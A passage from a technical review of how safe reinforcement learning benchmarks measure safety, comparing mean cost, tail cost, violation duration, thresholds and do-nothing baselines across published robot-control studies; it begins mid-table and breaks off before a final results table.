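| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is too high | 17 | 8 | 1 |
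| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Of the constrained methods' 111 safe results, 17 fall below the cutoff, so inactivity is not the usual explanation for a safe result in CRAX. It could account for much of FOCOPS's record, however, since nine of that method's 20 safe results are below the cutoff. On the easiest Velocity task, for example, FOCOPS earned 228 points against PPO's 5,376, with a cost of 3.1. Tomilin and colleagues report that it "barely learns" on that task and on Pathway and Lift. By safe percentage alone, FOCOPS would rank second of the eight methods, partly because of safe results on tasks it failed to learn.

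The win count is less vulnerable to this problem because a win requires reward as well as safety, but an agent can still win with very little reward. On the hardest level of Lift, where the six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the floor, all the safe methods earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1. P3O won with 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 135.9.

An agent with a low reward isn't always idle. On the hardest level of Reach, PPO-Lagrangian earned only 9 per cent of PPO's reward but had a cost of 23.1, nearly the full allowance. The arm evidently touched hazards regularly while achieving little, so inactivity explains little of its cost score.

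### Low cost from unfinished tasks

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give more direct evidence that agents can lower their cost by not finishing the task. In their tasks, an agent has to reach a target at low cost without entering an unsafe region. They compared their own method, RAPCPO, with several others, including Sauté and CPPO, which limits the CVaR of cost. They found that Sauté and CPPO often lowered their costs by "failing to complete the task and remaining in safe but unproductive regions".

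Their results also make it possible to estimate how often each method reached the target. They give the average cost of successful runs, of unsuccessful runs and of all runs together. For Sauté on the PointGoal task, these averages are 61.0, 81.8 and 73.6. If $s$ is the share of successful runs, then

$$61.0\,s+81.8\,(1-s)=73.6,$$

so $s$ is about 39 per cent. The same calculation for RAPCPO gives 79 per cent, close to the 78 per cent that Pan and colleagues report directly. Dividing the average cost of all runs by the success rate gives the cost per success.

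| Method on PointGoal | Average cost per run | Estimated success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPCPO | 61.5 | 79% | 78 |
| Sauté | 73.6 | 39% | 187 |
| CPPO | 97.4 | 45% | 218 |
| RESPO | 132.6 | 80% | 165 |

RESPO, which limits expected cost, had a far higher average cost per run than Sauté but succeeded twice as often. Sauté incurred less cost even on successful runs (61 against 125), but it failed so often that its total cost per success was higher than RESPO's.

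In another experiment, on a one-legged hopping robot, Pan and colleagues varied the success probability that RAPCPO was set to achieve. At zero, the robot stayed nearly still, with minimal cost, and very rarely reached the target. At settings from 0.1 to 0.7, it usually reached the target, with a moderate increase in cost.

These results apply only partly to Safety Gym. On PointGoal, the cost is control effort, calculated as three times the squared size of the action, so every movement adds cost and a robot minimizes it by staying still. Safety Gym's robots incur no cost for moving as long as they avoid unsafe objects. Pan and colleagues also set the other methods' cost limit at the average that RAPCPO achieved, which was probably hard for them to meet. They regard the strict methods as effective at avoiding unsafe regions when only a few states trigger the constraint. The experiments show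 that a low cost can result from not finishing the task, but not how often this happens when costs mark actual hazards.

### Cost reductions compared with unconstrained SAC

Comparing a method with an unconstrained agent can make the method look better than it is, as a study on Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium tasks shows. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained agents without access to the cost signal. Their method, SafeQIL, learned from 40 human demonstrations per task and treated situations unlike the demonstrations as probably unsafe. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm trained on reward alone.

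| Task | SAC: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, Goal | 27.47, 49.15 | 5.27, 34.22 | 11.39, 0 |
| Point robot, Circle | 58.81, 392.20 | 27.06, 29.28 | 24.28, 0 |
| Car robot, Button | 19.49, 299.27 | −3.81, 70.11 | 14.11, 0 |
| Car robot, Push | 1.50, 245.36 | −0.62, 57.20 | 7.46, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost in all four tasks, by between 30 and 92 per cent. To weigh this against the lost reward, Papadopoulos and Vouros divided the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward:

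$$\rho=\frac{\text{percentage fall in cost}}{\text{percentage fall in reward}}.$$

They treat a higher $\rho$ as better but don't name a minimum. The part-time agent can serve as one, with a $\rho$ of 1, because stopping SAC for part of each episode reduces reward and cost by the same percentage. SafeQIL's $\rho$ is 0.38 on Goal, 1.71 on Circle, 0.64 on Button and 0.54 on Push, so it beats the part-time agent only on Circle. On Goal, an agent that ran SAC's policy for a fifth of each episode would match SafeQIL's reward at a cost of about 9, compared with SafeQIL's 34.

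On Button and Push, SafeQIL's rewards were negative, with costs of 70 and 57. Both tasks reward progress towards a target, so a parked car should earn about zero. It would have earned more than SafeQIL in both tasks, almost certainly at a lower cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros nevertheless chose SafeQIL as the best of the learned methods on Button, partly because a competing method with half the cost had a reward of −14.12.

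The SafeQIL paper's tests of the method's components also show that an agent can achieve a low cost while failing at its task. When the part of the training objective that fits the demonstrations was removed, cost on Goal fell from 34.22 to 8.41, the lowest of any version tested, and reward fell to −3.71. The paper describes this agent as having collapsed into pure risk aversion, but it would rank as the safest version on cost alone.

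The human demonstrator, who steered by keyboard, incurred no cost and earned positive rewards in every task. This is the study's best evidence that low cost and useful work are compatible. The demonstrator's reward was lower than SAC's in three tasks, as a real trade-off between reward and safety would produce, but about five times SAC's on Push. The need to avoid cost therefore can't explain the learned agents' poor results on Push.

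### Adding a do-nothing agent

Neither Ray and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues included a do-nothing policy among their baselines. Adding one would take almost no effort because it needs no training. The experimenter sends a zero action at every step and records the return and the cost. A policy of random actions would also be useful, because it would separate the effects of aimless movement from those of stillness. Doggo's designers intended random actions to keep it upright and move it around a little.

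An agent that does nothing can still incur safety costs. In Safety Gym's Button tasks, moving gremlins could run into a parked robot. In CRAX's Reach task, an inactive arm that started on top of a danger zone would incur a cost at every step.

The return may not be zero either. In CRAX's Height task, the humanoid's reward at each step is

$$r_t=v+1-0.01\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is its forward speed and $a$ is its action. A humanoid that stayed up for all 1,000 steps without moving or using its motors would collect 1,000 points. (A real one would probably collapse, which is a reason to measure the baseline and not just calculate it.) On the middle level, PPO earned 3,532 and PPO-PID earned 1,087. Dividing one by the other suggests that PPO-PID did 31 per cent as well. Measuring both from the idle score gives a very different figure:

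$$\frac{J_r-J_r^{\text{idle}}}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}-J_r^{\text{idle}}}=\frac{1{,}087-1{,}000}{3{,}532-1{,}000}\approx 0.03 .$$

PPO-PID had a cost of only 5.4 in this setting and counted as safe. Its reward could have come from a robot that barely moved or from one that ran well but fell early. Episode lengths and distances would distinguish these cases.

### Cost per goal and cost at matched return

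Road-safety statistics account for inactivity by counting crashes per mile driven. The equivalent for a navigation task is cost per goal reached. On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, PPO had a cost of 2.7 per point of reward and PPO-Lagrangian had 0.7, so PPO-Lagrangian's lower cost came mainly from a change in how it moved. Reports of this ratio should include the number of goals reached, because an agent that reaches only one goal, without incident, gets a perfect score. The ratio is undefined for an agent that reaches none.

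A stronger control is to compare agents with about the same return. If one has a much lower cost, neither inactivity nor poor performance can explain the difference. Tomilin and colleagues illustrate this with the paths of two agents through one episode of the same task. PPO drove straight through danger zones and reached 33 goals. CRPO went around most of the zones and still reached 31. One episode proves little, but the averages for this task agree with it, and some other results are even clearer:

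| Task | Unconstrained agent: return, cost | Constrained agent: return, cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRAX Goal, easiest level | PPO: 36.6, 100.4 | PPO-Lagrangian: 34.3, 24.9 |
| CRAX Push, easiest level | PPO: 64.5, 227.7 | FOCOPS: 64.3, 24.4 |
| CRAX Goal, middle level | PPO: 30.0, 97.3 | P3O: 64.1, 23.4 |

On Push, FOCOPS matched PPO's return at about a ninth of the cost, but it barely learned several walking tasks. Its low costs therefore seem to come from hazard avoidance in some tasks and from inactivity in others, a difference that an average over tasks would hide.

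On the middle level of Goal, P3O earned twice as much reward as PPO, which breaks the Safety Gym pattern of cost rising with return. The extra reward should not be credited to hazard avoidance, because PPO-Sauté also earned about twice as much as PPO, with a cost of 126.9. It is more likely that PPO learned this task poorly and is a bad guide to the best possible return.

On Safety Gym's Point robot, CPO also matched PPO's return (1.005 normalised) with about half the unsafe steps during training (a cost rate of 0.514). But its final cost was above the threshold, so the ranking rule puts it below PPO-Lagrangian, which met the threshold more closely with about a third of the return. PPO-Lagrangian therefore has the better safety score, even though there is better evidence that CPO avoids hazards while doing the task.

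These matches arose by chance, but researchers can also create them. They can save copies of the unconstrained agent throughout training and pick the one whose return equals the constrained agent's. However, an early copy is likely to be clumsy and may hit more obstacles per goal than the finished agent, which would make the constrained agent look better than it is. Parking the finished agent for part of each episode avoids this problem and sets a stricter standard.

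## Experiments that score the same agents in several ways

Two safety measures that rank the same agents similarly provide convergent evidence that both reflect one construct. The evidence is stronger when the measures have little else in common. The mean and the CVaR of cost come from the same episodes and the same cost function, so they tend to agree even if the cost is unrelated to harm. Agreement between a cost score and a count of collisions is stronger evidence.

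*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a simulated robot that drives to a goal among obstacles. A step costs 1 if the robot is dangerously near an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. The table gives the five methods that learned from the cost, including the paper's own method, VIA.

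| Method | Average cost | Episodes with a collision | Episodes that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCPO | 1.17 | 4.0% | 90.0% |
| VIA | 1.52 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| WCSAC | 1.79 | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.22 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.52 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

Cost and collisions have a correlation of .96. Only RCPO and VIA rank in a different order on the two measures, and the differences between them are small compared with the variation in the results. The convergent evidence is therefore good, since near approaches were a good guide to collisions in this task. The discriminant evidence is poor, because cost also has a correlation of −.92 with reaching the goal. Most episodes that missed the goal ended in a collision, which explains this correlation.

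He and colleagues also calculated the share of states in which each policy's action would stay within safety margins despite any small error in its sensor readings. TD3, an algorithm trained on reward alone, scored 98.4 per cent, above RCPO's 97.4, although TD3 collided in 15 per cent of episodes. Tolerance of sensor error is worth measuring, but it is evidently different from avoiding collisions.

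### Mean cost and the worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming compared mean cost with the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They tested five algorithms on PointGoal1, the easier constrained Goal task, and two of them on each of PointGoal2 and PointButton1. The cost threshold was 25. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of total cost that came from the worst tenth of episodes.

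| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Share of cost in worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
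| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |

One of the nine results was safe by mean cost but not by tail cost, and the other eight were unsafe by both. The tail measure changed the ranking of methods more than it changed which results counted as safe. On PointGoal1, CPO has the lowest mean cost but the second-highest tail cost, while the other four methods keep the same order on both measures.

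The two agents with the most concentrated costs also had the lowest returns. A plausible reason is that a robot that hardly moves has no cost in most episodes, but has a cost of 1 at every step if it stops inside a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation. If it is right, inactivity can lower an agent's mean cost while producing high costs in the tail.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found much closer agreement between mean and tail costs. They trained SAC-Lagrangian and four related risk-averse algorithms on a shortened PointGoal1, with ten seeds each. Mean costs ranged from 3.9 to 15.5 and worst-quarter costs from 10.0 to 31.0, and the two had a correlation above .99. Most of that correlation comes from SAC-Lagrangian, which had far higher costs than the rest. Still, all five agents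 earned returns between 32 and 35, so none was idle. Mean and tail costs seem to agree when the agents are competent and similar, but not when some of them have stopped attempting the task.

Tail scores are also noisier, since Tetteh and Fleming compute each one from ten episodes per trained agent. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of CVaR constraints become unreliable when violations are rare, as they should be for a safe agent.

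### Attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the worst tenth under 25 without losing the return. They used four families of stronger constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one seed each:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs): the agent learns to predict whether a violation lies ahead, and the prediction affects how it weighs reward against safety.
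- Budget as state (4 runs): the agent observes how much of its cost allowance is left, and receives a penalty in place of its reward once it has overspent.
- Tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs): the weight on cost responds to the bad episodes among the last ten, where the usual method responds to the mean.
- Tail estimates for each action (9 runs): the agent predicts a distribution of future costs for every action and pays a penalty based on the high end.

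All four failed in the same way. As the constraints tightened, return approached zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

The last experiment covered four navigation tasks, including PointGoal2 and PointButton1 again, and four tasks in which a walking robot has a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, a method they adapted from McCarthy and colleagues. Of the 24 combinations of method and task, ten had a mean cost within 25. Two of those ten had an average tail above 25, both on PointPush1, where OQ-SAC's mean was 20 and its tail was 204. If the tail has to be within 25 for every seed, three more fail, leaving five of the ten.

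Those five are all on speed-limit tasks. No method had a safe tail on any navigation task, and no return there exceeded 8. A walking robot can respect a speed limit in every episode by slowing down, whereas a navigating robot meets a new arrangement of hazards each time. Tetteh and Fleming also note that the tail was controllable where safe and rewarding episodes were common, though they acknowledge that their data cannot separate this from other differences between walking and navigation. The result raises a concern about construct validity, because safe tails appeared only where the cost caps performance and not where it marks a hazard.

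Agents also didn't need to be trained on the tail to have a safe tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost was also safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and it got more reward on Hopper (1,246 against 877).

### How long a violation lasts

A total cost of 12 could be one long stay in a forbidden area or a dozen brief visits. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long stays are more harmful, and that they teach the agent less about where the boundary lies. They proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which applies to training and not to the finished agent. The calculation has five steps:

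1. Choose a part of training, such as the last third.
2. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects before updating its policy, take the highest of these values.
4. Keep the highest tenth of the rollout values, or some other chosen fraction.
5. Average the values that remain.

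In symbols, the value of a rollout $D$ in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length.

Suppose a 50-step episode has a cost at steps 11 to 18, at step 30, and at steps 40 to 42. The total cost is 12 and the longest run of unsafe steps is 8, so the episode's value is 8/50, or 0.16. If the 12 unsafe steps came in four separate runs of three, the value would be 0.06. A rollout containing both episodes scores 0.16, the higher of the two values. If the last third of training has 20 rollouts and the two highest scores are 0.30 and 0.20, the EMCC for that third is their mean, 0.25.

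Eckel and colleagues trained five methods on SafetyPointCircle1, a version of the Circle task. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrangian weight with a barrier function, a penalty that grows as the agent nears the limit.

| Method | Return | Final cost | Cost rate over training | EMCC, last third of training | Episodes per rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 35.5 | 13.2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 20 |
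| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 74.7 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 20 |
| WCSAC | 1.3 | 92.7 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1 |
| SAC-LB | 44.5 | 119.5 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 57.5 | 182.4 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1 |

SAC-Lagrangian has the highest final cost and cost rate but the lowest EMCC. This is unsurprising in the Circle task, because a robot that circles quickly would leave and re-enter the permitted strip on every lap, producing many short violations and a high return.

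The last column shows that the comparison is uneven. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collect 20 episodes per rollout, and step 3 scores each rollout by its worst episode. If episodes are independent, keeping the top tenth of rollouts means judging these two methods on roughly their worst 0.5 per cent of episodes, but the other three on their worst 10 per cent. This difference may account for some of CPO's disadvantage against SAC-Lagrangian.

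Comparing only the three methods with one episode per rollout removes the problem, and the reversal remains. Among WCSAC, SAC-LB and SAC-Lagrangian, final cost rises from 93 to 182 while EMCC falls from 0.64 to 0.21. The two measures agree, however, for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. All these figures are averages over only three seeds, and each final cost comes from ten episodes per seed, so the exact values are not very reliable.

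Other researchers do not seem to have adopted EMCC since 2024. However, *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026), a study of agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, makes a similar distinction. It counts both collision steps and collision events, which are unbroken runs of collision steps, so that one long scrape along a wall does not look like many separate accidents.

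### Which question each measure answers

Disagreement between two measures is a fault only if both are meant to capture the same aspect of harm. The table lists the main options.

| Measure | Question | Harm it suits | When it will disagree with mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation count (mean cost) | How much unsafe behaviour is there per episode, on average? | Wear that builds up over many episodes | – |
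| Probability of any violation | How many episodes contain a violation? | A single contact that can injure someone | A few episodes hold most of the violations |
| Tail cost | How bad are the worst episodes? | Losses too large for an operator to absorb at once | Costs are very uneven between episodes |
| Duration | How long does the longest violation last? | Overheating, where a pause allows recovery | Agents make many short violations or a few long ones |
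| Severity | How bad is one violation? | Impacts at different speeds | Short contacts can be violent |

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, score a policy by its probability of entering an unsafe state before it reaches the goal or runs out of time. They argue that a car has to keep its distance at every moment, and that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole journey. Because their score depends only on whether a violation occurs, a run with a single graze counts the same as a run with a long series of crashes.

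Tetteh and Fleming's data show that an agent can do better on this kind of score and still have a worse tail. They trained agents with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1, using one seed. The agent trained with two hazards stayed within a cost of 25 in 94 per cent of episodes, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes was 116. The agent trained with four hazards stayed within 25 in only 62 per cent of episodes, but its worst tenth averaged 82. The two-hazard agent's return was −0.4, compared with 27.3 for the four-hazard agent, which again fits a robot that is harmless unless it gets stuck in the wrong place.

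Pham and colleagues found that, across six agents, between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of successful episodes included at least one contact. They also added a guard that vetoes risky forward moves. When the simulator let agents slide along walls, the guard left the success rate unchanged but raised the share of successes without contact by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. This is useful discriminant evidence, because the intervention changed the collision measure without changing task performance. When the simulator stopped agents at walls instead, the guard also raised the success rate, by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. What a collision does to the agent therefore partly determines whether hazard avoidance and performance appear separate.

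Even a well-measured cost can fail to show how agents perform during the events that matter most. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents to keep a building comfortable through occasional power cuts. The cost measured departures from the desired temperature over a whole month. WCSAC had the lowest mean cost, 623, and SAC-Lagrangian the highest, 773. But during power cuts, SAC-Lagrangian left the least energy demand unmet (0.61 against WCSAC's 0.66), and McCarthy and colleagues' own method broke the temperature limit least often. The differences are small, but an operator worried about power cuts would not choose WCSAC, despite its better cost score.

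Severity is the hardest of the five to recover afterwards. A log of zeros and ones does not record how fast the robot was moving, so the simulator has to measure severity at the time, as it does in some of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks. Duration is a poor substitute for severity, because a robot that hits a wall at full speed and bounces off has a run of only one unsafe step. EMCC measures duration, although Eckel and colleagues describe it as a measure of severity.

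### Variability of return beside harm

The usual tools for measuring steadiness come from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019). Chan and colleagues measured variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. For each, they calculated the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) and the conditional value at risk, or CVaR (the average of the worst results). On simulated robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies ranked relatively poorly for reliability. This is discriminant evidence that steadiness and task performance are distinct. The results don't cover hazards, because Chan and colleagues recorded no safety costs.

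Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, put two of these measures beside a count of harm. They trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under several reward functions, with 25 training runs for each, and counted how many machines an attacker controlled. The count does not depend on the reward. These are the results for a simulator called MiniCAGE:

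| Reward given to the agent | Compromised machines, average | Compromised machines, worst 5% of episodes | Variation over training time (thousandths) | Variation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus while the attack is contained | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Bonus and penalty | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Standard detailed reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Penalty when the key server is hit | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

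The agents trained on the penalty alone were the steadiest by both measures, but they let the attacker take about twice as many machines. In a second simulator, the agents that varied least over training time had the fewest compromised machines (2.00), and those that varied second least had the most (10.29). Steadiness did not predict harm in either simulator. However, the measure of variation over time uses the training reward, whose scale differs from row to row, so part of the contrast may come from the units. The mean and tail also disagree elsewhere in the table, where the standard reward ranked third on average but had the best worst case.

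Tetteh and Fleming report how much the return varied between seeds on the speed-limit tasks. The table below lists the method with the smallest variation for each task.

| Task | Steadiest of three methods | Standard deviation of return between seeds | Its mean cost | Mean costs of the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 46 | 0 | 308, 548 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 40 | 2.9 | 0.9, 4.1 |
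| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian | 222 | 70 | 0.1, 7.5 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 129 | 52 | 1.6, 2.4 |

The steadiest method had the lowest cost on one task and the highest on two. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean return identifies the same four methods as steadiest. The evidence is thin, with only three to five seeds per method, but it doesn't support using low variance as a proxy for low cost. Similarly, in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), adding a vision-language model to PPO-Lagrangian changed the spread of returns between seeds on the hardest driving task without consistently changing the rate of catastrophes.

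*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) observes that safety constraints, by restricting what an agent does, can also remove sources of uncertainty in its reward. For instance, a delivery robot that has to stay off a busy road also avoids the road's unpredictable delays. This is a reason to expect some link between respecting constraints and earning steady rewards, but steady rewards don't show that an agent respects a constraint, since they can have many other causes.

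These results all concern variation during training or between training runs. None of the studies compares the variance of return across episodes of a single trained policy with that policy's cost, which would be the direct test. Tetteh and Fleming's episode records would allow this comparison.

### Early termination

Lee, Saglam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that a violation doesn't itself end the episode in the speed-limit tasks. But a fall can end it, so a robot that falls early may have a low total cost, like the sprinting humanoid described earlier.

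Eckel and colleagues found this effect in the Hopper task. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. EMCC, which divides by episode length, was 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB. They treat this as clear proof that SAC-LB explored more safely. However, the gap is modest for three seeds, and TRPO-Lagrangian was again scored more strictly, with ten episodes per rollout instead of one. The difference in episode length is more convincing evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian's low cost was misleading.

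An agent can also learn to end episodes early because this improves its objective. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates this with the task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright. When training minimises a cost and the episode ends if the pendulum leaves its permitted region, one local optimum is to drive the pendulum out and stop the cost from accumulating. Under a Lagrangian method, each further step adds $r-\lambda c$ to the agent's objective, where $r$ and $c$ are that step's reward and cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. If the agent has learned no behaviour that makes the sum of these terms over future steps positive, falling over is its best option. A bonus for every step that the robot stays up makes this less likely, and the standard walking tasks include one.

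Designers have a good reason to keep early termination. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned to control Hopper, Walker and Humanoid robots only with early termination. Letting test episodes continue after a fall would not help either, because a robot lying on the floor does not exceed the speed limit. Cost per step corrects for episode length but does not include falls, so they need to be counted separately.

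## Experiments that vary the threshold, the tuning and the random seed

Cronbach and Meehl recommended intervening and checking whether a test score changes as expected. A safety ranking should change when one agent starts to behave more dangerously than another, not when a researcher picks a slightly different threshold, adjusts a general training setting or uses a different random seed.

### The threshold of 25

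Ray and colleagues gave every constrained method in Safety Gym a threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows a cost on 2.5 per cent of steps. They didn't derive the number from a particular harm. They call a threshold a "human-selected hyperparameter", a setting fixed before training, and they left it out of the environments because they thought each system's designer should choose it. Many later studies still used 25.

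The same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on how long an episode lasts. Tomilin and colleagues use a threshold of 25 for all their tasks, but their episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1, this threshold allows the robot arm in the Reach task to be unsafe for an eighth of its episode, but allows the humanoid in the Velocity task to break its speed limit for only an eightieth.

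Researchers also tend to use the threshold as both the training target and the pass mark. A method that hits its target accurately will then end up just above the pass mark about half the time. Of the 57 results from constrained methods that counted as unsafe in CRAX, 20 had average costs between 25 and 27. Raising the pass mark from 25 to 27, with no retraining, would lift CRPO's share of safe settings from 58 to 88 per cent and change the winner in four of the 24 settings. On the easiest Goal task, for example, FOCOPS had the highest return but lost to PPO-Lagrangian because its cost was 25.1 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 24.9, a difference unlikely to matter to a buyer choosing between two robots.

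For agents that learn from recorded data, the threshold also affects which behaviour they copy. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) split recorded episodes at a cost threshold, 40 in their illustration. Their agent learns to avoid everything above it, so an episode with a cost of 41 counts the same as one with a cost of 400. It also learns to avoid the episodes below the threshold that have the lowest returns. Lowering the threshold to 20 would turn some of the episodes the agent learns to copy into ones it learns to avoid.

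### Thresholds that depend on the difficulty of the task

Some researchers choose a separate threshold for each task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained agents to work out the constraint from comparisons between pairs of episodes. (In the robot tasks, a program made the comparisons using the true costs.) They set thresholds ranging from 5 for tasks with a speed limit to 40 for Button, reasoning that a loose limit makes an easy task uninformative and a tight limit makes a hard task impossible.

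To check this, they repeated the experiment with a threshold of 20 for every task. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which they trained on the true costs as a reference.

| Task | Usual threshold | Return at usual threshold | Return at a threshold of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
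| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | Near zero |

Four times as much speeding raised returns by at most 7 per cent. On Push and Button, the tighter uniform limit pushed all four methods' returns towards zero, and Li and colleagues concluded that the test could no longer distinguish the methods. Three of the four did have almost identical returns on Push, between 1.77 and 1.90, but costs still distinguished PPO-BT from the others. PPO-BT, which had exceeded the usual limit on all three navigation tasks, also exceeded the new one, with a cost of 28.2, while the others had costs of about 20 or less.

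Choosing thresholds by difficulty is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it is an odd way to define safety because it gives the largest allowance to the task with the most dangerous surroundings. Button has moving obstacles as well as fixed ones, and its threshold is twice that of Goal. Ray and colleagues justified thresholds by saying that a system eventually becomes safe enough that further reductions in cost don't matter, but a harder task doesn't obviously make collisions matter less. An agent that averages a cost of 30 on Push counts as safe under these thresholds and unsafe under Safety Gym's.

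Li and colleagues also measured how far each method's final cost was from the threshold, in either direction. On Goal, the rival method RLSF did worse on this measure than PPO-BT, because its cost was 11.8 below the threshold while PPO-BT's was about 7 above it. The measure is reasonable for studying whether a method has inferred the right threshold, but as a safety score it would favor the method that exceeded the threshold.

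### A threshold of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* against any positive threshold when a violation is catastrophic, such as a robot colliding with a person. They say that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive threshold therefore confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm.

As evidence, they report that the amount of violation needed for learning to progress depends heavily on the task. It is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Push with the Point robot, and well below 1 on speed-limit and Circle tasks. It also varies with the algorithm, neural network and other training settings. These figures are close to some of the average costs that their agents reached when aiming for zero, so they may reflect the limits of current algorithms rather than a minimum that any learner would need. Either way,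 a threshold of 25 is far more generous on a speed-limit task than on a navigation task.

Their method, SB-TRPO, doesn't use a threshold. At each update, it estimates $c_k^*$, the lowest cost that the policy could reach in one step of limited size, and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that improvement:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.75, the update can increase reward as well as reduce cost. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives a version of CPO, whose updates aim only to reduce cost whenever the policy is over the limit.

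Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and setting the other methods' thresholds to zero. They reported the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no violation at all. They also reported the "safe reward", an average return that counts any episode with a violation as zero. (This has an awkward side effect: if an agent's returns are negative, a violation improves its safe reward.)

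SB-TRPO had a safety probability of at least 98 per cent on Circle and the two speed-limit tasks, but only 66 to 79 per cent on Push and Goal. On Goal with the Point robot, its average cost was 18, so it would have passed the usual threshold of 25. But 32 per cent of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes must have had an average cost of about 56.

Wagner and colleagues then retrained four of the other methods with a threshold of 15. These are the results for the same Goal task:

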